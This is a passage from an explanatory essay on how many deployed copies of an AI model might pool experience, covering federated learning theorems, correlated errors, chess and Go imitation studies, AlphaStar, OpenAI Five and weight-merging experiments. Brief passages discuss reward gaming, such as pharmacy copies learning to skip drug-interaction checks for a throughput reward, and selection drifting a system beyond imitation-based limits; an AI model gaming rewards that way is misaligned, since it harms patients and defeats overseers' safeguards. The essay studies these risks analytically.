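*Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markov Noise and Heterogeneity* (2022) proves that learning speed grows in proportion to the number of agents for several standard methods. These include temporal-difference learning, which corrects a forecast of future reward by comparing it with a later forecast. The proof holds even when each agent makes several updates of its own before pooling, and when each observation depends on the one before (Markovian noise), as in any real trajectory.

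Later theorems relax other conditions. *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels* (2023) proves a proportional speed-up even when the agents communicate over limited-capacity links that lose some messages. In *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024), the agents share one way of representing their surroundings but keep other parts of what they learn to themselves. This is closer to a thousand copies in different jobs, and N agents still need only 1/N as many steps to reach a given accuracy.

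These results are consistent with the trade-off. If one agent needs a thousand steps, a million agents can't finish in a thousandth of a step, so the speed-up can't stay proportional to the number of agents indefinitely. It stays proportional while noise is the main obstacle, because averaging removes noise. In the table, this holds up to roughly 100 copies, which learn 91 times as fast as one.

The 2023 theorem also covers policy evaluation, an especially favourable problem in which the agents estimate how well a fixed way of acting will turn out. Because they don't change how they act, they can keep collecting useful data without waiting for an improved version. The problem is harder for a learner who must correct one mistake before meeting the next, such as a trainee pharmacist.

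### Copies that see the same things

Averaging removes noise only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent. Copies of one model begin with the same misunderstandings, and if they do similar work they meet similar cases. Suppose that any two copies' errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n such errors has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single error, so n copies are worth only

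n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/r. If r is 0.01, a thousand copies count as 91 and a million count as about 100. In the worked example, a million copies that counted as 100 would need 15 months instead of 42 days.

The 0.01 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If r were 0.00001, a million copies would count as about 91,000 independent ones. McCandlish and colleagues note that their rule for how noise shrinks is strictly true only for independent examples, and they say their conclusions can be adjusted for correlated ones. But that adjustment needs a value for r, which for copies at work would depend on the job and on how the company divides it among them.

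A company could lower the correlation by giving its copies different work. If it divided a million copies among 100 jobs, with r still at 0.01 within each job and no correlation between jobs, each group of 10,000 would count as 99. The total would rise from 100 to about 9,900, but the count within any one job would be 99, almost the same as the 100 for the whole million before.

This calculation also assumes that the shared error changes from one round to the next, so that later rounds can average it out. They can't average out a permanent misunderstanding. If every pharmacy copy misreads an abbreviation in the same way and nobody corrects it, a million copies will repeat the mistake for as long as they work there.

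### Patel's thousand consultants

Patel seems to have moderated his expectations of pooling in 2025. TheZvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel's earlier view that pooling might cause an intelligence explosion "even if there's no more algorithmic progress". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still expected continual learning to be the main source of improvement once AI systems reach human level, but he now thought returns would probably diminish. The first thousand copies deployed as consultants would each learn a great deal, he wrote, and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

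The overlap formula gives the same pattern if r is 0.01. The first thousand copies then count as 91, the second thousand add about four, and the remaining 998,000 add fewer than five combined. Patel gave no such figures, but his guess is, in effect, that consultants' experiences are about this repetitive.

A reader of the essay disagreed because many jobs involve many different rare but important cases. In AI research, the reader expected even the billionth copy to come across something important that no other copy had seen. If a dangerous reaction between two drugs has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up at a given pharmacy in a given week, a thousand copies, each at a different pharmacy, have a 0.1% chance of seeing it that week, and a million copies have a 63% chance. Almost no human pharmacist would ever see it. The value of the later copies therefore depends on how much harm or benefit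 comes from such rare cases, and on whether a copy that sees one recognises it. Neither Patel nor the reader offered data on this, and the answer probably differs a good deal between consulting and medicine.

Patel also pointed out that much of what people learn at work is useful only there. He described a dinner at which a biologist said part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the training would have to start again at the next laboratory and for the next small task. The surgeons who operated at two hospitals seem to have had the same difficulty. Experience from another copy may be useless if its job is too different, though it is redundant if the jobs are too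 similar.

### What a thousandfold more experience buys

Patel suggested that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies. Under a power law, error falls in proportion to experience raised to some negative exponent:

error = c × E^(−a)

Patel didn't suggest a value for the exponent a. If a is 0.3, a thousand times as much experience cuts the error about eightfold, and each halving of the error takes ten times as much experience as the one before. If a is 0.1, the same thousandfold increase would only halve the error.

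Even so, the calculated gain can be large. The 2,500 years of experience that Steinhardt's copies gather in a day equal 100 careers of 25 years. With an exponent of 0.3, a learner with that much experience in one trade would make about a quarter as many errors as an equally efficient learner with one career's experience. In some trades, this would be enough to surpass the best person alive.

For an imitator, though, error is the difference between what it does and what the demonstrator would have done. As its error falls following the power law, it becomes more like the demonstrator. This improvement can take it past the demonstrator only if it also learns which attempts went better than usual.

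Multiplying this discount by the one for overlap would count repeated cases twice. Repetition is one reason returns diminish, so a power law fitted to real data already includes its effect. The power law describes how much experience each further improvement needs, and the limit on rounds is a separate constraint on how long a given amount of learning takes.

### Skills that have to come in order

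Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might learn, raised a version of the pooling question while discussing how long such a system would take to train. He imagined ten copies of a model with a mind like an eight-year-old's. For an hour, one reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asked whether the ten could then become one model that had learned everything and was no worse off than if it had done the ten things one after another.

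Byrnes thought most people in machine learning would say yes at once and a biologist would call it impossible. His own guess was in between. He was "cautiously optimistic" that a model could get 30 years of experience in less than 30 years if the subjects were different enough and the copies merged and separated again often enough. But he thought some things had to be learned in order, as people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra. He didn't know how much time the merging would save.

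Another participant objected that brains are no evidence against merging. Animals can't split and rejoin, so evolution would never have produced the ability even if it were useful. The participant added that anyone about to enter a maze full of traps would want to watch as many other people as possible go through it first. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but nobody in the exchange could tell him whether it would cut the 30 years to 15, 5, or 2.

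A puzzle gives some idea of how little extra copies help when steps must be done in order. A corridor has 20 locked doors, each with ten keys, only one of which fits. Using a wrong key ends the attempt. Ten copies can try all the keys to the first door at once, pool the result and start on the second door in the next round, so they need 20 rounds. A million copies can try every combination for six doors in each round, so they need four rounds, which is five times as fast with a hundred thousand times as many copies. Finishing in one round, with no pooling along the way, would take 10²⁰ copies.

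Real skills seldom have to be learned in such a strict order. A good learner can often guess the next step, and textbooks already contain many of the steps. But the puzzle suggests why Byrnes wanted his copies to merge often. When each lesson depends on the last, a few copies that pool their experience frequently can achieve more than a great many that pool it rarely.

### Slow learners in large numbers

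A commenter on Patel's essay accepted that AI systems need much more data than people do, but argued that this might not matter. A collective of copies might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the collective could still learn new jobs faster than people do. It could also choose what data to collect. If conversations with customers showed that the copies were bad at some task, the collective could build exercises for that task and train on them.

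The basic arithmetic is right. 20,000 copies would gather experience at twenty times the rate needed to keep pace with one trainee. Steinhardt's 2,500 years a day would count as two and a half human years, so the copies would gather the equivalent of a full career in ten days. This assumes that the copies all work in one trade and that their experiences don't overlap.

The worked example shows where the argument could fail. The skill takes the copies at least a million attempts, so a person who learns from a thousandth as many would need 1,000 hours of practice, or 25 weeks at 40 hours a week. A thousand copies would take 12 weeks and a million would take six. The million copies also need about 1,000 hours, so they would finish before the person only because they work nights and weekends. If the skill took at least 100 rounds instead of 1,000, they would need four or five days. Whether a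 collective of poor learners can overtake people therefore depends on how many rounds real jobs require, which can't be determined from the amount of data alone.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar case about AI systems that do AI research. It argues that they would outnumber people and think faster, but would generalise less well and need more examples. On its account, the lack of human data would make each stage of progress harder by roughly the same amount. Each stage might take 50% longer, but if the stages were already getting shorter, they would keep getting shorter. This follows as long as the added difficulty is constant. But if each halving of error takes ten times as much experience as the last, the supply of experience would have to grow just as quickly.

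The reader who defended slow learners made one exception for winning a war, which the collective couldn't learn this way "because it can't deploy 1000 copies into 1000 different wars." A thousand copies working in a single war might learn a lot about supplying an army or reading maps, but they would all see the same side win. As evidence about how to win, their records would have a correlation close to 1 and would together count as little more than one record.

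The same is true of a currency reform or a country's response to a new epidemic. Copies could practise on simulations as often as they like, but they would learn to do well in the simulation and would discover what it had left out only in a real war. Human generals also experience few wars, but people learn more from a single example. Both people and copies can read about past wars, so pooling gives copies little advantage in such cases, and if they still need far more examples than people do, they may do worse.

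## Game-playing programs that began by imitating people

Games give the best measurements of how quickly a program can go from human level to beyond it because, unlike wars, they can be repeated many times, with a clear winner each time. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once learned from 1.28 million games in a single day. The famous examples are seven to ten years old, but they remain useful because DeepMind tested AlphaGo and its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, both as pure imitators and after they had learned from their own games. More recent work has studied what imitation can do by itself.

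### Chess without the blunders

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks to imitate weak chess players. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess, written out as text, and kept only those by players rated below a cap. Each network learned to predict how the text would continue. Its training text did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. If a network failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game. To rate a network, they had it play 300 games against a chess engine set to three strengths.

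The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 1500 would take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. But the network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

The gains depended on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible move a probability, and at temperature 1 it plays a 40% move 40% of the time. A temperature of τ raises the probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1, so lowering it favours the most likely move. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, then at temperature 0.1 the network plays the first one 90% of the time. The networks did best at 0.001, where they almost always played the most likely move.

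At temperature 1, Zhang and colleagues proved, even a perfect imitator can't beat its best demonstrator, provided that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the move in any position. If the k demonstrators have average scores R₁ to R_k, the imitator's score is

(R₁ + … + R_k)/k

and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it.

A low temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of several mistakes, none of them more than 15% of the time. At temperature 1 the imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but near zero it always does, because the players' errors are independent and no single mistake is as common as the best move. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature imitator can outperform even a single expert, if the expert makes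 only random mistakes. An imitator of one pharmacist who is sometimes tired could therefore be a little better than the pharmacist.

The vote makes things worse when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of them make it in a given position, a low-temperature network makes it every time. This may be part of why the effect vanished at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They support this with the finding that moves varied less in the games with higher rating caps, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often, mostly near the start or end of a game.

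The improvement also came mainly from a few positions. Over 100 games by the network with the lowest cap, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains on some moves. We would expect this if the network was mostly avoiding blunders. A rating of 1500 is still far below any professional's, so the network surpassed the players it learned from but came nowhere near the limit of individual human play. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

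### Merging what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from two others by using a fictional world of people and places. Simulated experts each knew some facts about this world and were wrong about the rest. The researchers trained language models on what the experts wrote, then asked the models about the facts.

The majority-vote effect has been called skill denoising. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

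Skill selection works even if non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as the people who know a subject produce most of the examples about it. For two experts, a and b, this requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert answers a given question, g is the share of the training examples on that question that come from that expert, and E is the average over all questions. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Jobs usually meet this condition, because pharmacists fill most of the prescriptions and customs brokers fill in most of the customs forms. An imitator trained on both could pass any one person in breadth without reward or search.

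Skill generalization is harder because it means answering questions that no single expert can. One expert may know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but neither knows where the book's author was born. The model knew almost all the individual facts, yet it answered only 34% of these combined questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Varied phrasing in the training text raised its accuracy to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. These were small models, and larger ones might do better. But the result suggests that a merged model can know both facts needed for an insight, like the economist's and the physicist's, and still usually fail to connect them.

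None of the three effects covers what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, which they leave to future work. The programs that beat human champions made discoveries, and they needed more than imitation to do so.

### AlphaGo: eight days after imitation

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began building AlphaGo by training a network to imitate strong players. After three weeks of training on 160,000 games from a Go website, it could predict 57% of the players' moves. The researchers then copied the network and improved the copy by self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. In one day, they ran 10,000 batches of 128 games and updated the copy's weights after each batch. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

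Next, they generated 30 million more games of self-play, took one position from each, and spent a week training a value network to predict who would win from a given position. The finished program also used search, which means that it tried out many continuations before each move. The ratings show how much the parts added:

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1,517 |
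| With search, but only networks trained on human games | 2,416 |
| With the value network as well | 2,890 |
| The same program on many machines | 3,140 |

The imitation network was probably weaker than the people it imitated, who ranked between 6 and 9 dan on the website. A rival program that had reached 6 dan there was rated 1,929. In October 2015, the version of the program that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Fan was rated 2,908 and won two of five faster, informal games. It took only eight days of training, plus the time to generate the 30 million games, to get from a program that played like a good amateur to one that beat a professional.

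Search accounts for much of the gain. It added about 900 points to the imitation network without any training on self-play, and the value network added about 470 more. If the components are added in a different order, the value network adds 660 points, so the split is approximate. AlphaGo also kept using the original imitation network to suggest moves, because it worked better for this than the one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. But search isn't imitation either, since it favours the moves that lead to the most wins.

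DeepMind later found that it didn't need the human games. A new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and passed its predecessor in 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It had played 4.9 million games after three days. DeepMind (2017) reports that it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a world champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 after 40 days, against 3,739 for that earlier version. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a more general successor, AlphaZero, which started from random play and reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours.

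### AlphaStar: penalised for not playing like a person

Human examples mattered much more in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, and then 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The imitator's average rating of 3,699 put it above 84% of ranked players, but this was near the bottom of the range it had learned from and about 2,500 points below the experts in the final batch.

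Twelve agents then played against one another and against saved older versions, each in 16,000 matches at once. If the matches ran at ordinary speed, each agent played for about 1,900 years in the 44 days of training. AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of ranked players after 27 days and above 99.8% of them at the end. The comparison covered about 90,000 players on the European server, so roughly 180 people there still ranked higher, and AlphaStar came close to the individual human limit but didn't pass it.

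Throughout this training, the agents received a penalty whenever their choices differed from the imitator's, and this helped AlphaStar improve. In a smaller test, the imitator scored 936, and self-play without the penalty raised this only to 1,020. With the penalty, the score rose to 1,400, and an added reward for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. An agent with no human data scored 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent exploring by chance would almost never find the thousands of correct steps a new strategy takes, so staying close to human play kept AlphaStar trying strategies that could work. A much stronger penalty would presumably have kept it at the imitator's level, but a mild one does not guarantee that a system will stay within human limits.

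### Twenty thousand apprenticeships

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, started from random play and never imitated anyone. This section includes it because OpenAI published how much it practised. In April 2019 it beat the world champions two games to none. By then it had played 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

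Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared an earlier version's daily practice to 100 human lifetimes of play. This comparison assumes that becoming a professional takes at least 12,000 hours, according to BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands*, or up to 20,000, according to PCGamesInsider.biz. OpenAI Five's full 45,000 years of practice come to 394 million hours, between 20,000 and 33,000 times as long as a person needs to become a professional.

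This exchange rate is rough. The human hours are those needed to become a professional, and the champions had presumably played more. People also learn from coaches and other players, and know what a map or a shop is before they start. But much of OpenAI's training went into versions of the game and the program that the team later changed. When Berner and colleagues trained a new model from scratch with the final set-up, it took two months and a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the old one. If the amount of practice also fell to a fifth, the rate would be about 4,000 to 6,000.

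Even at the higher rate, the program needed less time than a person. Someone who practises ten hours a day takes more than three years to reach 12,000 hours. This supports the argument that a large collective of slow learners can overtake people, at least in a game. But eight times as much play behind each update made early training only about 2.5 times as fast, which was less than the team had hoped for from earlier work on the critical batch size. They thought the gain might be larger later in training.

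### What the score contributes

All these programs learned from huge numbers of games played side by side, but they also knew who had won. AlphaGo's training makes it possible to separate the two, because its rules for imitation and self-play are almost the same. In simplified form, they are

imitation: change in w ∝ ∂ log p(a|s)/∂w

self-play: change in w ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s)/∂w

Here w is a weight, and p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s. In self-play, z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Imitation makes the expert's move more likely, while self-play makes a move more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

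Without z, the program would only be imitating itself, and the pool would teach it nothing about how to act. Since the network chooses each move a with probability p(a|s), the average change is

Σ p(a|s) × ∂ log p(a|s)/∂w = Σ ∂p(a|s)/∂w = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A million copies would merely measure this zero more precisely. The calculation assumes that the copies play at temperature 1. At a lower temperature, training on their games would make them choose their favourite moves more often, as the temperature setting already does. Copies at work could still learn facts from what they saw, such as how a customs office replies. But to learn to act better by imitation alone, they need demonstrations by people, and pooling those gives the kinds of gain that Zhang, Abreu and their colleagues measured.

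A company might try to keep its system an imitator by training it to imitate only the attempts that went well. This is the self-play rule again, with z equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose copies use an unusual method in 10% of their attempts, and it succeeds 60% of the time while everything else succeeds 40% of the time. The unusual method then makes up 14% of the successes. If the company trains on these, deploys the new model and repeats the process, the ratio of unusual to ordinary attempts grows by half each round. After ten rounds, the model uses the unusual method 86% of the time.

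The same arithmetic applies to a method that the human demonstrators would use once in a million attempts. Cohen's proof shows that such behaviour stays rare in an idealised imitator, but here it would become the model's usual choice after about 35 rounds. A million copies would try the method about once per round, whereas one copy might need a million attempts to try it once. Pooling makes it likely that some copy finds the method early, and the grading then makes it common. In practice, a single success among a million attempts could easily be luck or get lost in training, so a real system would probably take longer.

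A model trained with a reward on pooled experience is therefore no longer just imitating, even if it began as a perfect copy of a person. One round of selection on human records doesn't improve a system much, as AlphaStar's rating of 3,699 after training on experts' wins suggests. Repeating the selection on the copies' own attempts is the danger to a design that relies on imitation to keep a system within human limits, because each round starts from behaviour already less like the demonstrator's.

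### From a game to a pharmacy

Every game of self-play has a loser, so AlphaGo's day of practice included 1.28 million defeats, which harmed no one. A pharmacy can't let its AI copies fail half the time. The copies also lack the opponent that self-play provides, one that improves as fast as they do, so their cases won't get harder as they become ready for harder ones.

A pharmacy's results are also harder to score. Even in Dota, where it is clear who won, Berner and colleagues found it important to add rewards for things like collecting resources, which they chose using their own knowledge of the game. In a pharmacy, a similar reward for prescriptions filled per hour could teach the copies to stop checking for dangerous drug combinations.

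OpenAI Five's training data also went out of date quickly. Games could last two hours, and when the team waited for whole games to finish, the data reached training thousands of updates late and was often useless or harmful. In later tests, data only a few minutes old slowed learning significantly, and so did using the same data two or three times. The final system therefore sent records of unfinished games to training and refreshed the players' weights about once a minute. A company that retrains every weekend would run into the same problem after its first few updates. AlphaStar's training included corrections for outdated data, so the problem may be less severe with other methods, but a company can't expect a week's records to support as many useful updates as a week of self-play.

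Jobs also change while people are learning them. OpenAI Five trained through more than twenty changes to the game and to its own design, and its developers used methods to carry its skill over after each one. This saved a great deal of time, but the model trained from scratch ended up stronger. A model that has to keep learning through every new drug and regulation might likewise settle at a lower level than one trained from scratch.

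Some work resembles a game. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or check a proof line by line, thousands of times an hour. Simulation can also sometimes replace physical practice. OpenAI used the same training system to teach a program, entirely in simulation, to turn a block with a robotic hand, then tried it on a real hand. But OpenAI also warned that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any contest between two teams that could run in hundreds of thousands of simultaneous simulations. Training an AI to do a pharmacist's work this way would require simulated patients.

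## Experiments on combining what copies learned in their weights

Copies that work in pharmacies and customs offices might learn separately for a week before anyone combines what they know, which gives their weights far more time to diverge than those of OpenAI Five's copies had. Researchers have recently tested several ways to combine what separate language models have learned. They usually train a few models on different skills, combine them, and measure how much of each skill the combined model keeps.

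### Training one model on everyone's records

In pooled fine-tuning, researchers collect the copies' trajectories, filter or score them, train one model on what remains, and replace every copy with that model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, did the first three steps with four specialists that started from the same 8-billion-weight language model. The specialists had learned mathematics, searching for facts, customer service for an online shop, and following detailed instructions. Each specialist attempted the problems in its own training set eight times. The researchers kept the attempts with the right result and correctly formatted tool use, removed near-duplicates, and trained a single model on the rest. According to *ACLArena*, Microsoft used a similar method for its model MAI-Thinking-1.

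Keeping only the successes is again a mild form of training on reward. The operator also has to choose the mixture of records carefully, since a skill with far more records than the others can dominate training at their expense.

### Adding up the changes

In weight averaging, the operator combines the copies' changes with a formula:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + λ_K(θ_K − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ₁ to θ_K are the weights of the K copies after training, and each λ is a coefficient the operator chooses. A copy's task vector is its weights minus the starting weights, and adding or subtracting task vectors is called task arithmetic. Setting every coefficient to 1/K gives the plain average of the copies, while setting every coefficient to 1 adds all the copies' changes to the starting weights.

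The copies need to start from the same weights because otherwise units in the same position may compute different things, as in the network with two swapped units. Models that start from the same weights also tend to stay in a region of weight space where mixtures of them still work.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and two copies change them as follows:

| Case | Pharmacy copy | Customs copy | Sum | Average |
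|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | (+0.2, 0) | (+0.2, 0) | (+0.4, 0) | (+0.2, 0) |
| Opposite directions | (+0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Different weights | (+0.2, 0) | (0, +0.2) | (+0.2, +0.2) | (+0.1, +0.1) |

If two copies learn the same thing, averaging their weight changes gives the right result, while adding them makes the change too large. If their changes are opposite, they cancel under either method, and the merged model loses both lessons. If the copies change different weights, adding keeps both changes in full, but averaging halves each one. With a thousand copies doing unrelated jobs, averaging would shrink each change to a thousandth of its size. An operator would therefore want to add the changes, which works only if they rarely overlap.

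Researchers measure the overlap between two changes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. The three cases in the table have similarities of 1, −1 and 0.

### Merging often or only once

Copies can also merge repeatedly. In federated averaging, they train separately for m steps, average their weights, and resume training from the average. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, analysed a version in which each copy learns from a different reward. Setting m to 1 amounts to training one model on all the rewards together, while setting it to the length of the whole run gives a single merge at the end.

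Ghari and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the merged model can fall short of the best possible one. When every copy takes part in every round, one term in this limit grows roughly in proportion to (m − 1)², where m is the number of steps between merges. That factor is 0 if the copies merge after every step, 81 if they merge every ten steps and 998,001 if they merge every thousand. The proof assumes a much simpler error surface than a neural network has, and the real shortfall may be far below the limit. They suggest that a moderate value of m may work best in practice. Still, the result fits Byrnes's guess that copies would have to merge often.

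### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found that interference depends heavily on how a model learned each skill. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Only the first is imitation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, either all at once or one after another. The table gives the percentage of test questions it then got right:

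| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Examples, mixed together | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Examples, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed together | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The model's score fell by an average of 23.1% after it learned from examples in stages, and rose by an average of 24.9% after reinforcement learning in stages. Both figures are averages of relative changes. Most of the fall comes from logic, where the score dropped by 71%, while scores in the other three subjects fell by about 7% on average. The differences in programming are small enough to be due to chance.

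The damage appears after a single stage. When the model learned only science from examples, its science score rose by 8.6 points and its logic score fell by 21. On average, learning one subject from examples raised that subject's score by 4.0 points and lowered the other subjects' scores by 5.1. Reinforcement learning on one subject raised that subject's score by 6.8 points and the others' by 2.3.

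Zhu and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights. The overall change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was about 7.4 for learning from examples and 0.03 for reinforcement learning. Learning from examples moved 93% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while reinforcement learning moved only about 20% of them that far.

The changes for different subjects also overlapped much less after reinforcement learning than after learning from examples. Their cosine similarity was about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for learning from examples, where the changes for some pairs of subjects pointed in opposing directions. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so the reinforcement learning changes overlapped no more than chance would produce.

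### Why scores might interfere less

Zhu and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that a model that learns from its own answers only has to make some of them more likely, whereas one that learns from examples has to become more likely to give answers it might never have written on its own.

The second reason is that reinforcement learning compares answers with one another. Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The training program subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the spread, so each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If we write the gradient for answer k as s + dₖ, where s is the part that all four answers share, the update is proportional to

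(s + d₁) + (s + d₂) − (s + d₃) − (s + d₄) = d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄

What right and wrong answers have in common cancels out, leaving only their differences. When a model copies examples, the common part remains, and it might include general habits, such as how long an answer should be, that don't suit another subject.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this limits how strongly the gradients for two subjects can interfere. But their measure of interference combines the gradients' size with their overlap, so it would also shrink if the gradients got smaller while still pointing in opposite directions. The evidence that the directions are unrelated comes from the measurements and from a looser argument about very high-dimensional spaces.

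The difference in size may also be unusually large in this experiment. Learning from examples moved the weights about 250 times as far, compared with typically three to seven times in *ACLArena*.

### Training apart, then merging

If the changes barely overlap, copies should be able to learn at the same time and add up their changes at the end. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training four copies, each on a different subject, using models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The merged model scored 94% to 95% as high as the specialist copies in their own subjects when the copies had learned by reinforcement learning, but only 65% to 67% as high when they had learned from examples.

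The 95% includes credit for the many questions that the model could already answer. By the same measure, the 7-billion-weight model would have scored 90% with no extra training. Its specialists had improved on it by an average of 6.5 points, and the merged model kept 3.3 of those points, or about half. The smaller merged model kept 6.6 of 9.3 points, or 71%. Merging the copies that had learned from examples left the two models 9.2 and 16.4 points below where they had started.

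Two refinements helped. The first, TIES, drops the smallest changes and, where copies' changes move a weight in opposite directions, keeps only those in the dominant direction. With TIES, the merged models kept 8.0 points of the specialists' 9.3-point gain and 5.1 of their 6.5-point gain. The other was to add up the changes and then train the merged model briefly, on 5% as much data as the original training. This raised the gains to 10.7 and 8.0 points, slightly more than the specialists had achieved, which suggests that a little joint training can repair most of the damage from merging.

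In a further test, they left one copy's change out of the sum. The score in that copy's subject fell by 7.1 points on average, and the other scores rose by 0.6. This is good evidence that the four changes were mostly separate.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found the same pattern but a smaller advantage for reinforcement learning. They merged models two at a time across five tasks. Depending on the merging method, models trained on examples lost 18% to 22% of their performance, and models trained with reinforcement learning lost 7% to 17%. Logic puzzles again suffered most. The advantage also held when they tested models of up to 24 billion weights on three of the tasks.

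Ren and colleagues also checked whether merging does harm simply by disturbing a model's weights. It doesn't seem to, because random changes of the same size hardly affected performance. One of their explanations is that reinforcement learning updates shrink as a model improves, because the scores hardly differ once nearly every answer is right, whereas a model trained to copy examples keeps changing at much the same rate.

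Imitators learn from examples, so these results suggest that separately trained imitators will merge badly. But an operator who can collect the examples can train one model on all of them instead of merging weights. In the tests with 1.5 billion weights, a model trained on all four sets of examples gained 5.2 points, compared with 5.5 for the separate specialists. With 7 billion weights, the combined model gained 4.7 points and the specialists gained 3.8. Interference between weights therefore does little to stop a pool of imitators from becoming broader than any one of them.

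### Specialists as teachers

Several AI developers now combine specialists by distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version they use, the student writes its own answer to a problem. At each point in the answer, the specialist for that subject gives the probability it would have assigned to every possible next token. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured as

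D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is 0 when they agree completely. A student that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 full sets of probabilities to learn from, which is far more information than a single pass or fail.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into one student. Each teacher had already been trained in its own field with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often follows merging weights or mixing reinforcement learning tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness and safety. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes one with five, which cover scientific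 reasoning, several kinds of image understanding and the use of computer screens. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 did something similar.

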